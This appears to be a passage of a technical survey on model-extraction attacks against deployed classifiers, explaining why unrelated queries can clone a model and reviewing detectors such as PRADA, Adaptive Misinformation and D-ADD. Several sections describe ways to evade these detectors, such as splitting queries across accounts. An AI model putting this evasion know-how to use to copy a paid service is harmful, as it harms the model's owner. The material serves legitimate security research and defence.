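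These prompts resemble the test tasks. Liu and colleagues tested the clones on six sets of questions and drew prompts for the pool from five of those sets, though they kept the test questions separate. Using these prompts to copy a model's ability to solve school mathematics problems, for example, is equivalent to querying a bird classifier with new photographs of the same species.

Related and unrelated queries are also harder to tell apart for a chat model. A bird classifier has one narrow task, while a chat model has learned from text on almost every subject, so hardly any sensible prompt is unrelated to its training data. A copier who wants one skill can still send prompts unrelated to that skill, but the benchmark does not test this separately.

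TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the only test set that did not contribute to the pool. The clones started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned from a 70-billion-parameter one, and scored between 26% and 34% on TruthfulQA. The main comparison does not include the smaller model's score before copying, so we cannot tell from these results whether prompts from other datasets taught it anything about this task.

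## Why unrelated queries can teach a deep network's task

Photographs with almost no birds in them have taught a clone to recognise 200 species, and strings of random words have taught another to judge film reviews. This seems odd if each query is a lesson about a class, since a picture of a sofa contains nothing about sparrows. It makes more sense if each answer is a measurement of the target's parameters. That explanation has four premises:

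1. A soft label contains many numbers, so one query can reveal a good deal about the target.
2. The target uses the same parameters for unrelated inputs as for inputs from its task.
3. The queries differ enough from one another to bring all the relevant parameters into play.
4. The clone already has features close to the target's, so it has less to learn.

The evidence for these premises is uneven. Soft labels and ready-made features help a great deal, but clones have learned without them.

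### A target with two features

The last layer of a classifier weighs up features that the earlier layers have computed. Suppose a target has two classes, A and B, and its earlier layers reduce any input to two features, $\varphi = (\varphi_1, \varphi_2)$. The last layer turns them into the log-odds of A, which are another way of writing its probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot\varphi + b, \qquad w = (2,-1),\quad b = 0.5$$

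The copier wants to find $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. We assume for now that the clone computes the same features as the target. The copier sends three inputs and converts the probabilities into log-odds.

| Features of the query | Target's probability for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| (3, 3) | 0.971 | 3.5 |

Each answer gives one equation:

$$w_1 + b = 2.5, \qquad w_2 + b = -0.5, \qquad 3w_1 + 3w_2 + b = 3.5$$

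Adding the first two equations and multiplying by three gives $3w_1 + 3w_2 + 6b = 6$. Subtracting the last equation leaves $5b = 2.5$, so $b = 0.5$, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. The clone then gives the same output as the target on every input.

This calculation does not depend on what the inputs depict. A and B could be two species of bird, and the queries could be images of a sofa, a lorry and a street. It requires only that the three feature points do not lie on a straight line. If they did, one equation would follow from the other two or contradict them. Rounding introduces little error here, since the copier gets 2.000, −0.996 and 0.498 from the three-decimal probabilities in the table.

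The same reasoning works for more classes. With $K$ classes and $d$ features, the last layer has $(K-1)(d+1)$ adjustable numbers that affect the probabilities, and each soft label supplies $K-1$ independent log-odds. So $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to determine them, however many classes there are. A ResNet-34 passes 512 features to its last layer, so 513 queries could determine about 102,000 numbers for a classifier with 200 bird classes.

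Orekondy and colleagues' bird clone still fell short of its target after 60,000 queries. Copying a real network is harder than in the example because the owner also adjusts the earlier layers when training the target. The clone therefore starts with somewhat different features from the target's and has to learn those changes too.

### What hard labels and narrow queries leave out

With hard labels, the three answers in the example are only A, B and A. The copier learns from them that $w_1 + b$ is positive, $w_2 + b$ is negative and $3w_1 + 3w_2 + b$ is positive. Many clones satisfy these conditions, including one with $w = (2, -1.5)$ and $b = 0$. But for a new input with features (1, 2), the target predicts A with probability 0.622, while this clone gives A a probability of 0.269 and predicts B.

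More queries would narrow the choice and gradually locate the boundary between the classes. They would never reveal how confident the target is, because doubling $w$ and $b$ changes the probabilities without changing any hard label.

A narrow query set causes a different problem, which soft labels cannot solve. Suppose the second feature is zero for every query. The weight $w_2$ is then always multiplied by zero, so it cannot be determined from any number of answers. The gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $\varphi_2$, so training also leaves $w_2$ at its starting value. A clone that starts with $w_2 = 0$ will learn the other two numbers perfectly but give the input (0, 1) a probability of 0.622 for A, while the target gives it 0.378.

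A feature that barely varies is almost as bad. Inputs with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) get probabilities of 0.924 and 0.923 after rounding. From this pair, the copier would estimate $w_2$ as −1.4 instead of −1. This may be why retina scans, which look much alike, made such poor queries for Atli and colleagues.

### A thousand classes from one photograph

In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) tested how much variety is enough by distilling a network with a single photograph. They cropped, rotated, sheared and recoloured the photograph to make a large set of patches, then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on them. The student started from random weights and received no true labels.

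The table gives results for a busy city scene. The teacher was a ResNet-18, and the student was a ResNet-50 with layers twice the usual width.

| Task | Classes | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (STL-10) | 10 | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| Objects (ImageNet-100) | 100 | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| Flowers | 102 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Scenes (Places) | 365 | 54.0% | 53.1% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 69.5% | 69.0% |

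The photograph contains almost none of ImageNet's thousand categories, yet the student came within half a point of its teacher's accuracy. It even developed a unit that responds to pandas. The method needs a very large number of queries because Asano and Saeed kept mixing and altering the patches during training, and each new version required another query to the teacher. The ImageNet student trained for 200 passes through the patches.

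Because the method uses only the teacher's outputs, it also gives a cleaner test of hard labels than the earlier copying experiments. The CIFAR students below are smaller than those in the previous table, but within each row, the students trained on soft and hard labels have the same architecture.

| Task | Classes | Soft labels | Hard labels | Hard divided by soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 0.98 |
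| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 68.7% | 60.8% | 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 69.0% | 43.8% | 0.63 |

The loss grows with the number of classes, as Atli and colleagues argued from less regular results. The tasks also get harder from top to bottom, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. Still, 43.8% on a thousand classes is far above chance, so soft labels are not essential.

Soft labels probably matter more for unrelated inputs than for related ones. Shafran and colleagues found that soft labels helped when the queries differed greatly from the training data and the copier had few real examples, and that the benefit shrank as the queries came closer to the task. This is expected, because no hard label is correct for an unrelated picture.

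Asano and Saeed also varied the source image. The ImageNet column gives a student's accuracy after 30 passes, well before the end of a full run.

| Source image | Pixels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4.9 million | 69.3% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Space, from the Hubble telescope | 4.8 million | 88.2% | 39.7% | – |
| Bridge | 1.1 million | 92.2% | 57.9% | 40.0% |
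| City | 4.9 million | 93.1% | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Animals | 2.8 million | 93.3% | 66.1% | – |

The noise image has as many pixels as the city image, but the ImageNet student trained on it did no better than guessing. The bridge image worked much better than the picture of space, despite having far fewer pixels. In a test of 23 more images, students tended to learn more from densely detailed pictures, which also have larger JPEG files. Noise makes large JPEG files too, so the detail presumably has to resemble the edges and textures of real scenes.

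How the researchers altered the patches also mattered. The CIFAR-100 student reached 55.1% with only flips and crops, and 68.7% when they also pasted part of one patch into another. The photographic material was the same, so the extra 13.6 points came from combining it in more varied ways.

In their experiments, one photograph goes surprisingly far, but more photographs still help. With a ResNet-50 teacher, the student reached 45.6% on ImageNet after 50 passes over patches from the city photograph, and 50.9% with patches from 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The same 1,000 pictures gave 62.5% when left uncut. Their claim that the city patches worked better than the patches from 1,000 pictures needs a correction, because it compares a student taught by a ResNet-18 on the city patches with one taught by a ResNet-50 on the others, and the ResNet-18 was the better teacher in their experiments.

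### Whether unrelated inputs involve the same parameters

In the two-feature example, one set of weights determines every answer. Shafran and colleagues describe a classifier for which this is not true. Its inputs are points $(x, y)$, and the task concerns only those with $x$ between 20 and 80. If the boundary between the classes were the line $y = \alpha x$ everywhere, the copier would need to find only one parameter, and two points from anywhere would be enough.

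Suppose the boundary follows a different line on each side of the task region. The whole boundary then has five parameters and takes at least six points to learn. With two different lines on each side, it has nine parameters and takes at least ten points. Points outside the region no longer help the copier learn the slope inside it, and the copier cannot ignore them without knowing where the region is.

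Shafran and colleagues argue that large models tend to behave in this local way, so the decision boundary in one region may not show where it lies elsewhere. In their view, unrelated queries work only if they are similar enough to the task's data or the trained model is predictable. They also built target models whose answers to unfamiliar queries had little to do with the task, and copying these models with unrelated queries worked much less well.

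An ordinary network falls somewhere between the single line and the separate lines. Take one made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). For any given input, some units are on and the rest output zero. As long as the same units stay on, the output follows a fixed linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. With one hidden layer,

$$V = W_2 D W_1$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights into and out of the hidden units, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

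A sofa and a sparrow will usually switch on different sets of units, so $D$ and $V$ differ, but $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the same for both. The answer for the sofa therefore carries information about the weights of every unit the sofa switches on, and of no other units. The separate lines correspond to a network in which unrelated inputs and task inputs share no units. Ordinary training on birds doesn't reserve units for sofas, so considerable overlap seems likely, though this is an inference from how the networks work.

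The appendix to *Knockoff Nets* illustrates what the overlap might consist of. It shows three ImageNet photographs to which the Caltech256 target gave probabilities of 0.96, 0.43 and 0.27 for "tomato", although none of the clone's training pictures contained a tomato. The target also gave some probability to classes such as grapes, boxing gloves, bowling balls and dice. Perhaps it was responding to rounded shapes or shiny surfaces, which real tomatoes also have. After training on answers like these, the clone gave a picture of a real tomato a probability of 0.94 for "tomato". Three photographs prove little, but they suggest how a picture without a tomato can still contain information about tomatoes.

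### Answers far from the training data

Even if the parameters are shared, the copier learns nothing from a target that gives the same answer to every unfamiliar input. Suppose the target in the two-feature example returned 0.5 for every unrelated input. All the log-odds would be zero, so the copier would conclude that $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ were zero.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers almost always give high-confidence predictions on inputs far from their training data. This is a defect in a classifier, which should give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it is useful to someone trying to copy the network.

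The cause is the linear formula. Suppose the two features are ReLUs, $\varphi_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $\varphi_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and consider inputs $(t, t)$ with $t > 0$. The log-odds are $2t - t + 0.5 = t + 0.5$, so the probability of A is 0.818 at $t = 1$, 0.971 at $t = 3$ and 0.99997 at $t = 10$. In a larger network, units may switch on or off as $t$ grows, but beyond some value of $t$ none of them switches again. The log-odds are then linear in $t$, so they rise or fall without limit unless the slope is zero.

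The example also has exceptions. For inputs of the form $(t, 2t)$, the two terms cancel and the probability stays at 0.622 however large $t$ becomes. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both negative, both units are off and the probability is again 0.622, so a query from that region reveals $b$ but nothing about $w$.

The copier needs answers that vary from query to query and are not all 0 or 1, so high confidence alone is not much use. At $t = 10$, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00, and the copier can no longer calculate the log-odds. A target that assigns almost all noise to one class with near certainty is about as uninformative as one that always returns 0.5. The result of Hein and colleagues makes a flat, uncertain response unlikely, but it does not guarantee an informative one.

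It also applies only loosely to photographs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence therefore cannot become arbitrarily high. A picture of a sofa may not be very far from a picture of a bird when distance is measured in pixel values. For bounded inputs such as images, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that lowers a network's confidence far from its training data. If a target were trained this way, it would presumably give more even probabilities for the strangest queries, which would make its answers less useful for copying.

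### Distillation as matching two functions

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, suggest treating the teacher and student in distillation as two functions that training should bring into agreement at as many points as possible. Engineers usually think of the teacher as a source of better labels, and on that view it makes no sense to have a classifier of cats and dogs label pictures of food. If the goal is agreement between functions, the inputs do not have to be sensible pictures. Beyer and colleagues blended pairs of images in random proportions, which takes the inputs outside the range of natural photographs, and trained for far longer than usual.

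They then tested whether the images had to be related to the task. Their teacher for recognising pet breeds was a very large network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. A student trained only on photographs of food, labelled with the teacher's probabilities for 37 breeds, classified pets with roughly 30% accuracy, compared with under 3% for guessing. A student trained on ImageNet images, which include many cats and dogs, did as well or almost as well as one trained on pet photographs, though training could take much longer.

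So agreement on food carries over only partly to pets, as one would expect if food photographs activate some of the features that distinguish breeds but not others. The food collection has about 68,000 training images, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the 30%.

Beyer and colleagues had the teacher answer every new crop and blend. When they instead calculated the teacher's answers once and reused them, the students did clearly worse and overfitted on small datasets. Someone using Knockoff Nets to copy a paid service is in this weaker position, because each new version of an image would be another query to pay for.

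The two-feature example also makes finding the weights look too easy, because solving three equations gives them exactly. A deep clone has to find millions of weights by gradual adjustment. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that students often remain surprisingly far from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly, and identified difficulties in optimisation as a key reason. Training may therefore fail to reproduce the target's behaviour even when the answers contain enough information to determine it. The study also found that a closer match does not always make the student generalise better, so here too higher fidelity does not guarantee higher task accuracy.

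*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) also questions whether a student's improvement comes from the teacher at all. In its experiments with a ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, the best test results came from a control with a random teaching signal. Genuine distillation hardly brought the students closer to the teacher. On one measure of distance, the closest distilled students scored 0.155, compared with 0.157 for control models without distillation.

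This is a good reason not to attribute every gain from distillation to knowledge passed on by the teacher, but it is a weaker objection to the copying experiments. In ordinary distillation, a student can also learn from true labels, so it could do well even if the teacher's outputs were meaningless. A clone trained on unrelated photographs has no true labels, so it can learn which of its 200 outputs belongs to which species only from the target's responses. If those responses were random, the clone would do no better than chance.

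### Whether the clone needs the target's features

The clone doesn't have to compute the same features as the target, although the two-feature example assumed that it does. Suppose the clone's features are the sum and the difference of the target's, $\psi_1 = \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ and $\psi_2 = \varphi_1 - \varphi_2$. The three queries now have features (1, 1), (1, −1) and (6, 0), and the same log-odds as before. Solving the equations gives weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and again $b = 0.5$. The clone's weights differ from the target's, but it gives the same answer to every input.

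The last layer can undo any rearrangement of this kind if the clone's features contain the same information in linear form, but it cannot replace a missing feature. For example, a clone that computes only $\varphi_1$ cannot distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 5), although the target gives them probabilities of 0.378 and 0.011. The clone's earlier layers would have to learn the second feature from the target's outputs, which takes many more queries.

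Pretraining on the same data can give two networks similar features, and in *Knockoff Nets* the targets and clones all began with ImageNet weights. This could help explain why ImageNet photographs worked as queries even against the retina classifier, although Orekondy and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Atli and colleagues got poor results against targets trained from scratch, but this does not show how much shared pretraining matters, because those targets also differed in size, design and optimiser. A clone does not need to start from exactly the same weights as its target. Their VGG-16 clones of ResNet-34 targets still reached at least 0.87×, and networks with such different structures cannot share starting weights. Both networks had learned from ImageNet, and similar features, perhaps arranged differently, would be enough to explain the result.

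Mazeika and colleagues provide a better test, because in two of their experiments the target and the clone had the same design and both started from random weights. In a third, both started from ImageNet weights. None of the targets had a defence.

| Target's task | Query set | Starting weights | Target's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Random | 94.0% | 89.8% (0.96×) |
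| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Random | 75.0% | 55.5% (0.74×) |
| Birds (CUB200) | Caltech256 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 58.7% (0.72×) |

The first row shows that copying can work very well without pretraining on either side, although CIFAR-100 is an easy case because it is so closely related to CIFAR-10. The second row swaps the two datasets, and the clone did far worse. The harder task and the narrower set of queries are more plausible reasons than the lack of pretraining, which was the same in both rows. The bird clone was pretrained but had a lower relative accuracy than either of the others, although its task is also the most specialised.

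The distillation experiments also suggest this. The student that learned ImageNet from one city photograph started from random weights. Beyer and colleagues compared random and pretrained starting weights directly, using ImageNet pictures to distil an ImageNet teacher. In short runs, the pretrained student was ahead by more than 2 percentage points. That lead had disappeared after 1,200 passes through the data, and after 4,800 the randomly initialized student was slightly ahead.

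Pretraining therefore seems to substitute for queries and training time. This matters much more to someone copying a model from 60,000 recorded answers than to a researcher who can query the teacher without limit. It would also explain why pretraining helped the text clones of Krishna and colleagues so much, since they had limited query budgets.

A student with random weights still shares some built-in assumptions about images with its teacher if both are convolutional networks. Both build features from small groups of neighbouring pixels and apply the same weights across the whole image. When Asano and Saeed tried vision transformers, which have fewer of these assumptions, accuracy on ImageNet reached at most 64%, compared with 69% for the best convolutional student. They suggest that the assumptions help the student extrapolate from the photograph to real objects. The clone may therefore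 need to be able to develop features like the target's, whether or not it starts with any of them. A decision tree or a kernel machine with a fixed kernel does not learn features in this way.

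## How much unrelated queries add, and what happens when the target withholds answers

An owner can try to prevent copying by recognising the copier's queries and refusing to answer them, or answering them misleadingly. This only works if those queries differ from the ones ordinary customers send.

### Measuring the distances between queries

Juuti and colleagues proposed a detector, PRADA, alongside their attacks. It examines the sequence of queries from one client instead of judging each query separately. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as the space of possible images, are nearly normally distributed, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's queries to follow a similar distribution. Queries grown from seeds produce a different pattern. If an attack changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1, the new picture is always $0.1 \times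 \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ away from the old one, so the same distance keeps recurring.

The detector handles each new query in four steps:

1. It notes which class the target predicts.
2. It calculates the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same client with the same predicted class. To save memory, it keeps only earlier queries that were not too close to one another.
3. It adds this distance to the client's list.
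4. Once the list has more than 100 entries, it discards outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score close to 1 if the distances are normally distributed. A score below a threshold $\delta$ raises an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues tested the detector on their digit and traffic-sign classifiers with 30 simulated customers, who each sent 6,000 images. The table shows how many queries each attack made before it triggered the alarm.

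| Target and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | Random class | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, $\delta = 0.96$ | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Signs, $\delta = 0.87$ | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, $\delta = 0.94$ | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The first 100 queries for the digits and the first 430 for the signs were seeds, so the detector usually caught the attacks that use seeds soon after the first synthetic image. Juuti and colleagues report that the detector found every earlier attack without false positives, and the table supports this. At $\delta = 0.87$ it missed their own attack, because that attack's large steps happened to produce distances like those between natural pictures of signs.

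Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack too, but the 0.1% false alarm rate doesn't account for customers who send many similar images in a row. For example, a car approaching a road sign may send 30 similar pictures of it. Such sequences triggered many false alarms at the higher threshold.

A copier can also send extra queries that make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself, and their simple attempts to make such queries failed. A copier can also defeat the detector by dividing the queries among enough accounts.

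Some of the simulated customers sent only uniform noise, and PRADA did not flag them at the thresholds chosen to avoid false positives. It would therefore presumably miss a copier who did the same. It can also miss someone using Knockoff Nets, who sends unaltered photographs from one collection, because the distances between those photographs can be as regular as the distances between a customer's.

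*D-ADD* tested this by setting PRADA to accept 95% of genuine queries. PRADA then accepted 95.5% of the CIFAR-100 images sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier and 95.6% of the clothing pictures sent to a digit classifier, which is no better than accepting 95% of all queries at random. It protected a flower classifier better, accepting only 17.7% of the indoor scenes sent to it.

### Recognising unrelated images

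Atli and colleagues built a detector that examines the content of each image. They took a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and trained a new last layer to separate the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested it on the target's test images and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs. The last column shows how many unrelated images they could detect using only the target's highest probability, while accepting the same share of genuine queries.

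| Target | Genuine queries accepted | Unrelated images detected | Detected from confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 56% | 63% | 87% |
| CUBS200 | 93% | 93% | 48% |
| Diabetic5 | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 99% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 28% |

Results were almost the same with photographs from OpenImages, which the detector had not seen in training. The copier therefore does not have to use the same collection as the owner for the detector to work.

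Caltech256 is the exception because many of its objects also appear in ImageNet. The detector has to classify a dog from one collection as genuine and a possibly very similar dog from the other as unrelated. Even at this low detection rate, it would reject 44% of genuine queries. Confidence looks better in this row only because it is also compared at a setting that accepts just 56% of genuine queries. When Atli and colleagues required 95% of genuine queries to be accepted, none of the three existing methods they tried detected more than 13% of the ImageNet photographs. They conclude that their detector suits specialised classifiers better than general ones.

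CIFAR-10 also shares much of its subject matter with ImageNet, yet its detection rate was 96%. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them for a network that expects 224 pixels makes them blurry. If the detector relied partly on this blur, a copier might evade it by shrinking the ImageNet photographs before sending them. Atli and colleagues did not test this.

The retina result shows why an owner cannot always rely on confidence, which exposed only 1% of the unrelated photographs there.

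Splitting the queries among accounts doesn't help the copier, because the detector checks each image separately. But at a detection rate of 93%, a copier who sends 100,000 photographs to the bird classifier gets about 7,000 answers.

### Answering with misinformation

A refusal shows the copier which queries to avoid. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed giving unrelated queries wrong answers instead. Their service runs two models, the real target $f$ and a misinformation model $\hat{f}$, and returns a mixture of their probabilities:

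$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat{f}(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

Here $y_{\max}$ is the target's highest probability for the input, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\nu$ is 1,000, which makes the switch between the two models very abrupt. With $\tau = 0.90$, an input with a $y_{\max}$ of 0.91 has an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005, so the client receives the real answer. At 0.89, $\alpha$ is about 0.99995 and the client receives misinformation.

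The misinformation model is trained on the target's own training images, but to avoid predicting the correct class. If $\hat{f}_y(x)$ is the probability it gives the correct class, training minimises $-\log(1-\hat{f}_y(x))$, which is smallest when that probability is zero.

The method depends on the target having low confidence on unrelated inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore also trained the target to give every class the same probability on a separate collection of unrelated images, a technique called outlier exposure. For the flower classifier, these images were indoor scenes.

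They report that the defence lowered the accuracy of clones by up to 40% while lowering the target's by less than 0.5%. Their most striking comparison is for the flower classifier, to which the copier sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The clone was 14.3% accurate under this defence and 63.6% accurate under an earlier one called Prediction Poisoning. Both defences lowered the target's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, a loss of about 7 points, which is much more than 0.5%.

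Prediction Poisoning changes the answers to all queries, including those from customers, in a way meant to misdirect the clone's training. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that the changed answers still contained information about the original ones. Even when the owner changed the answers so much that the target's accuracy fell to 0%, clones of the digit and flower classifiers were close to 50% accurate. They also tested a defence that alters the probabilities but leaves the top class unchanged. It hardly helped, because the copier could train on the top class alone.

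A copier who knows about Adaptive Misinformation could keep only the most confident answers, which are more likely to come from the real target. To prevent this, Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest making the two models equally confident in their answers. They also point out that the copier would still need many more queries, since the real target answers only a small share of the unrelated ones.

### Judging several queries together

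A customer may occasionally send a strange picture, and a copier may occasionally send one that looks genuine. *D-ADD* therefore evaluates a client's last 16 or 32 queries together. It uses the target's internal features, and stores the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the training images' features for each class $c$. It then groups the client's recent queries by predicted class and calculates the same statistics, $\mu'_c$ and $\Sigma'_c$. The difference for one class is the squared Fréchet distance:

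$$d_c = \lVert\mu_c-\mu'_c\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c+\Sigma'_c-2(\Sigma_c\Sigma'_c)^{1/2}\right]$$

The client's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of recent queries in each class.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the training images of dogs. A customer's recent dog pictures might have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.1, for a distance of 0.05. If a copier's supposed dogs have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 5. The two groups are easy to tell apart, even though a single picture with a value of 4 could have come from either client.

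If the score exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label. The table shows the accuracy of clones made with Knockoff Nets under this and three other defences. EDM combines several models trained to give different predictions for unrelated inputs, and CIP trains on examples of malicious queries collected in advance.

| Target | Target's accuracy | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | EDM | CIP | D-ADD |
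|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 97.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5% | 48.7% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 31.4% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 87.1% | 77.2% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 32.8% | 3.2% |
| Flowers | 88.8% | 82.4% | 27.2% | 30.2% | 12.9% | 6.9% |

D-ADD reduced every clone's accuracy to roughly chance. It also cut the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy from 89.0% to 10.2% in an attack that uses generated images and hard labels. The paper reports that the target loses under 0.1% accuracy in the worst case, but its results show losses of 0.28 points on MNIST and 0.37 points on CIFAR-100, which are still small. Adaptive Misinformation protected the target much less here than the flower result suggests, and not at all on CIFAR-100.

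The detector also has to accept customers' photographs that come from a different source than the training data. *D-ADD* tested this with STL-10 photographs as the customers' queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier. When the detector accepted 95% of these, it let through 5.7% of the copier's CIFAR-100 images, compared with 57.8% for a detector based on confidence at the same acceptance rate. One reason is that it moves each query's features towards the centres of the classes to which the target assigns high probability. This brings a customer's unusual dog photograph closer to the other dogs but barely moves most unrelated images.

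The defense is still vulnerable to a copier who divides the queries among accounts. The paper argues that this would take thousands of accounts because Knockoff Nets requires 6 million queries, but Orekondy and colleagues used only 60,000. The conclusion may still hold, because 60,000 queries would take 3,750 accounts if each account got 16 useful answers before detection.

### When the copier looks like a customer

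All these defences work only if the copier's queries differ from the customers'. Atli and colleagues argue that a realistic copier may know what the target is for and collect relevant unlabelled pictures from search engines or data vendors. A detector of unrelated images could then perform no better than chance. They consider this limit inherent to every defence of this type.

*D-ADD* treats people who send STL-10 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier as honest customers, and is designed to answer them correctly. But Correia-Silva and colleagues had used photographs from the same collection to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. A customer and a copier can therefore send the same pictures and differ only in what they do with the answers, which the owner cannot see.

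Against the defence in *D-ADD*, a copier with some real images does better to send only those than to add unrelated ones. In one test, the copier mixed 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images. The detector still recognised most of the mixture, so the clone was only 27.5% accurate. Training on the 5,000 real images alone gave a clone with 70.5% accuracy.

Other measures change how the service is run. Atli and colleagues mention charging customers in advance for more than 100,000 queries, checking their identity and limiting how fast they can send queries. These measures inconvenience honest customers, and rate limits only slow the copier down. Atli and colleagues conclude that owners should also consider watermarks, which can help prove copying afterwards, although they cannot stop it.

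### A target with a fake model inside

Defences can make unrelated queries less useful, but Shafran and colleagues wanted to measure how much copiers rely on them. They start from the earlier example, in which extra boundary lines outside the task region make a simple classifier harder to copy.

Each extra line adds a slope and an intercept, so the number of parameters rises from 1 to 5 and then to 9. With $k$ extra lines on each side, there are $4k+1$ parameters.

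Even nine parameters may take only ten points to learn, so the example alone doesn't show that copying becomes impractical. The outside region becomes a serious obstacle only if it is vast and complicated, as it could be for images. Shafran and colleagues therefore built a similar target for real tasks by combining an ordinary classifier with a fake model that answers unfamiliar queries.

The fake model has to give answers that look real but reveal nothing about the task. For each class, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the target's raw scores on 5,000 training images, so that they could draw new, typical scores for that class. They also grouped the training images' features into five clusters per class and used each cluster's centre as an anchor point. Five random rearrangements of the class names determine which class's scores each anchor returns.

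Suppose a client sends a picture of a house number to a CIFAR-10 target, and the target's highest probability is 0.62, below a threshold of 0.90. The picture's features are closest to the third anchor for "ship". If the third rearrangement replaces "ship" with "frog", the client receives scores typical of a frog. Pictures near the same anchor also receive frog scores, so the answers form a consistent pattern that a clone can learn. Shafran and colleagues confirmed that their clones learned some of this pattern and so used part of their capacity on a useless task.

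They show the resulting fall in clone accuracy only in graphs. For CIFAR-10, clones trained with unrelated queries ended up about as accurate as clones trained only on the copier's real data, or less accurate. ImageNet photographs also became much less useful for copying the Knockoff Nets targets that classify birds, indoor scenes and general objects. The copiers with the least real data lost the most.

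The effect was weaker on the text task MNLI when the queries consisted of Wikipedia sentences or random real words. The target was often as confident about these as about genuine queries, so the fake model seldom answered. The results for strings of random letters were more like those for images.

Making the answers to unrelated queries useless also harmed the target. The table shows how different thresholds affected the CIFAR-10 target when the researchers used a temperature of 2 to make its probabilities less extreme.

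| Confidence threshold | Genuine queries that got fake answers | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 0.90 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.95 | 40.5% | 60.4% |

Few owners would accept the losses in the last two rows. Shafran and colleagues say they built the hybrid to test a hypothesis, not as a defence.

The temperature also affects their estimate that only one random image in ten million is in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They count an image as in-distribution if the target's confidence exceeds 90%. The estimate is for a temperature of 2, but at the normal temperature of 1, 59% of random images meet this threshold. The estimate therefore reflects how they set up the network more than how rarely noise resembles a photograph.

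The experiment supports the claim that unrelated queries work only when the answers contain information about the task. The researchers had to add a second model to withhold this information, so the experiment does not show that ordinary targets withhold it.

### Adding unrelated queries to real ones

Shafran and colleagues also gave copiers different shares of the target's training images, without labels, and left the target unmodified. The table shows the accuracy of clones trained only on the target's answers to these images.

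| Task | 10% of training data | 50% of training data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.21% | 92.09% | 95.54% |
| MNLI | 77.85% | 81.94% | 83.64% |

Half the data was enough to come within 4 points of either target. For two easier tasks, reading house numbers and judging the sentiment of film reviews, 5% was enough to copy the target.

The copier then sent additional queries from other sources, bringing the total to the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, unrelated queries improved the clone by "up to 50%" when the copier had 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% when it had half.

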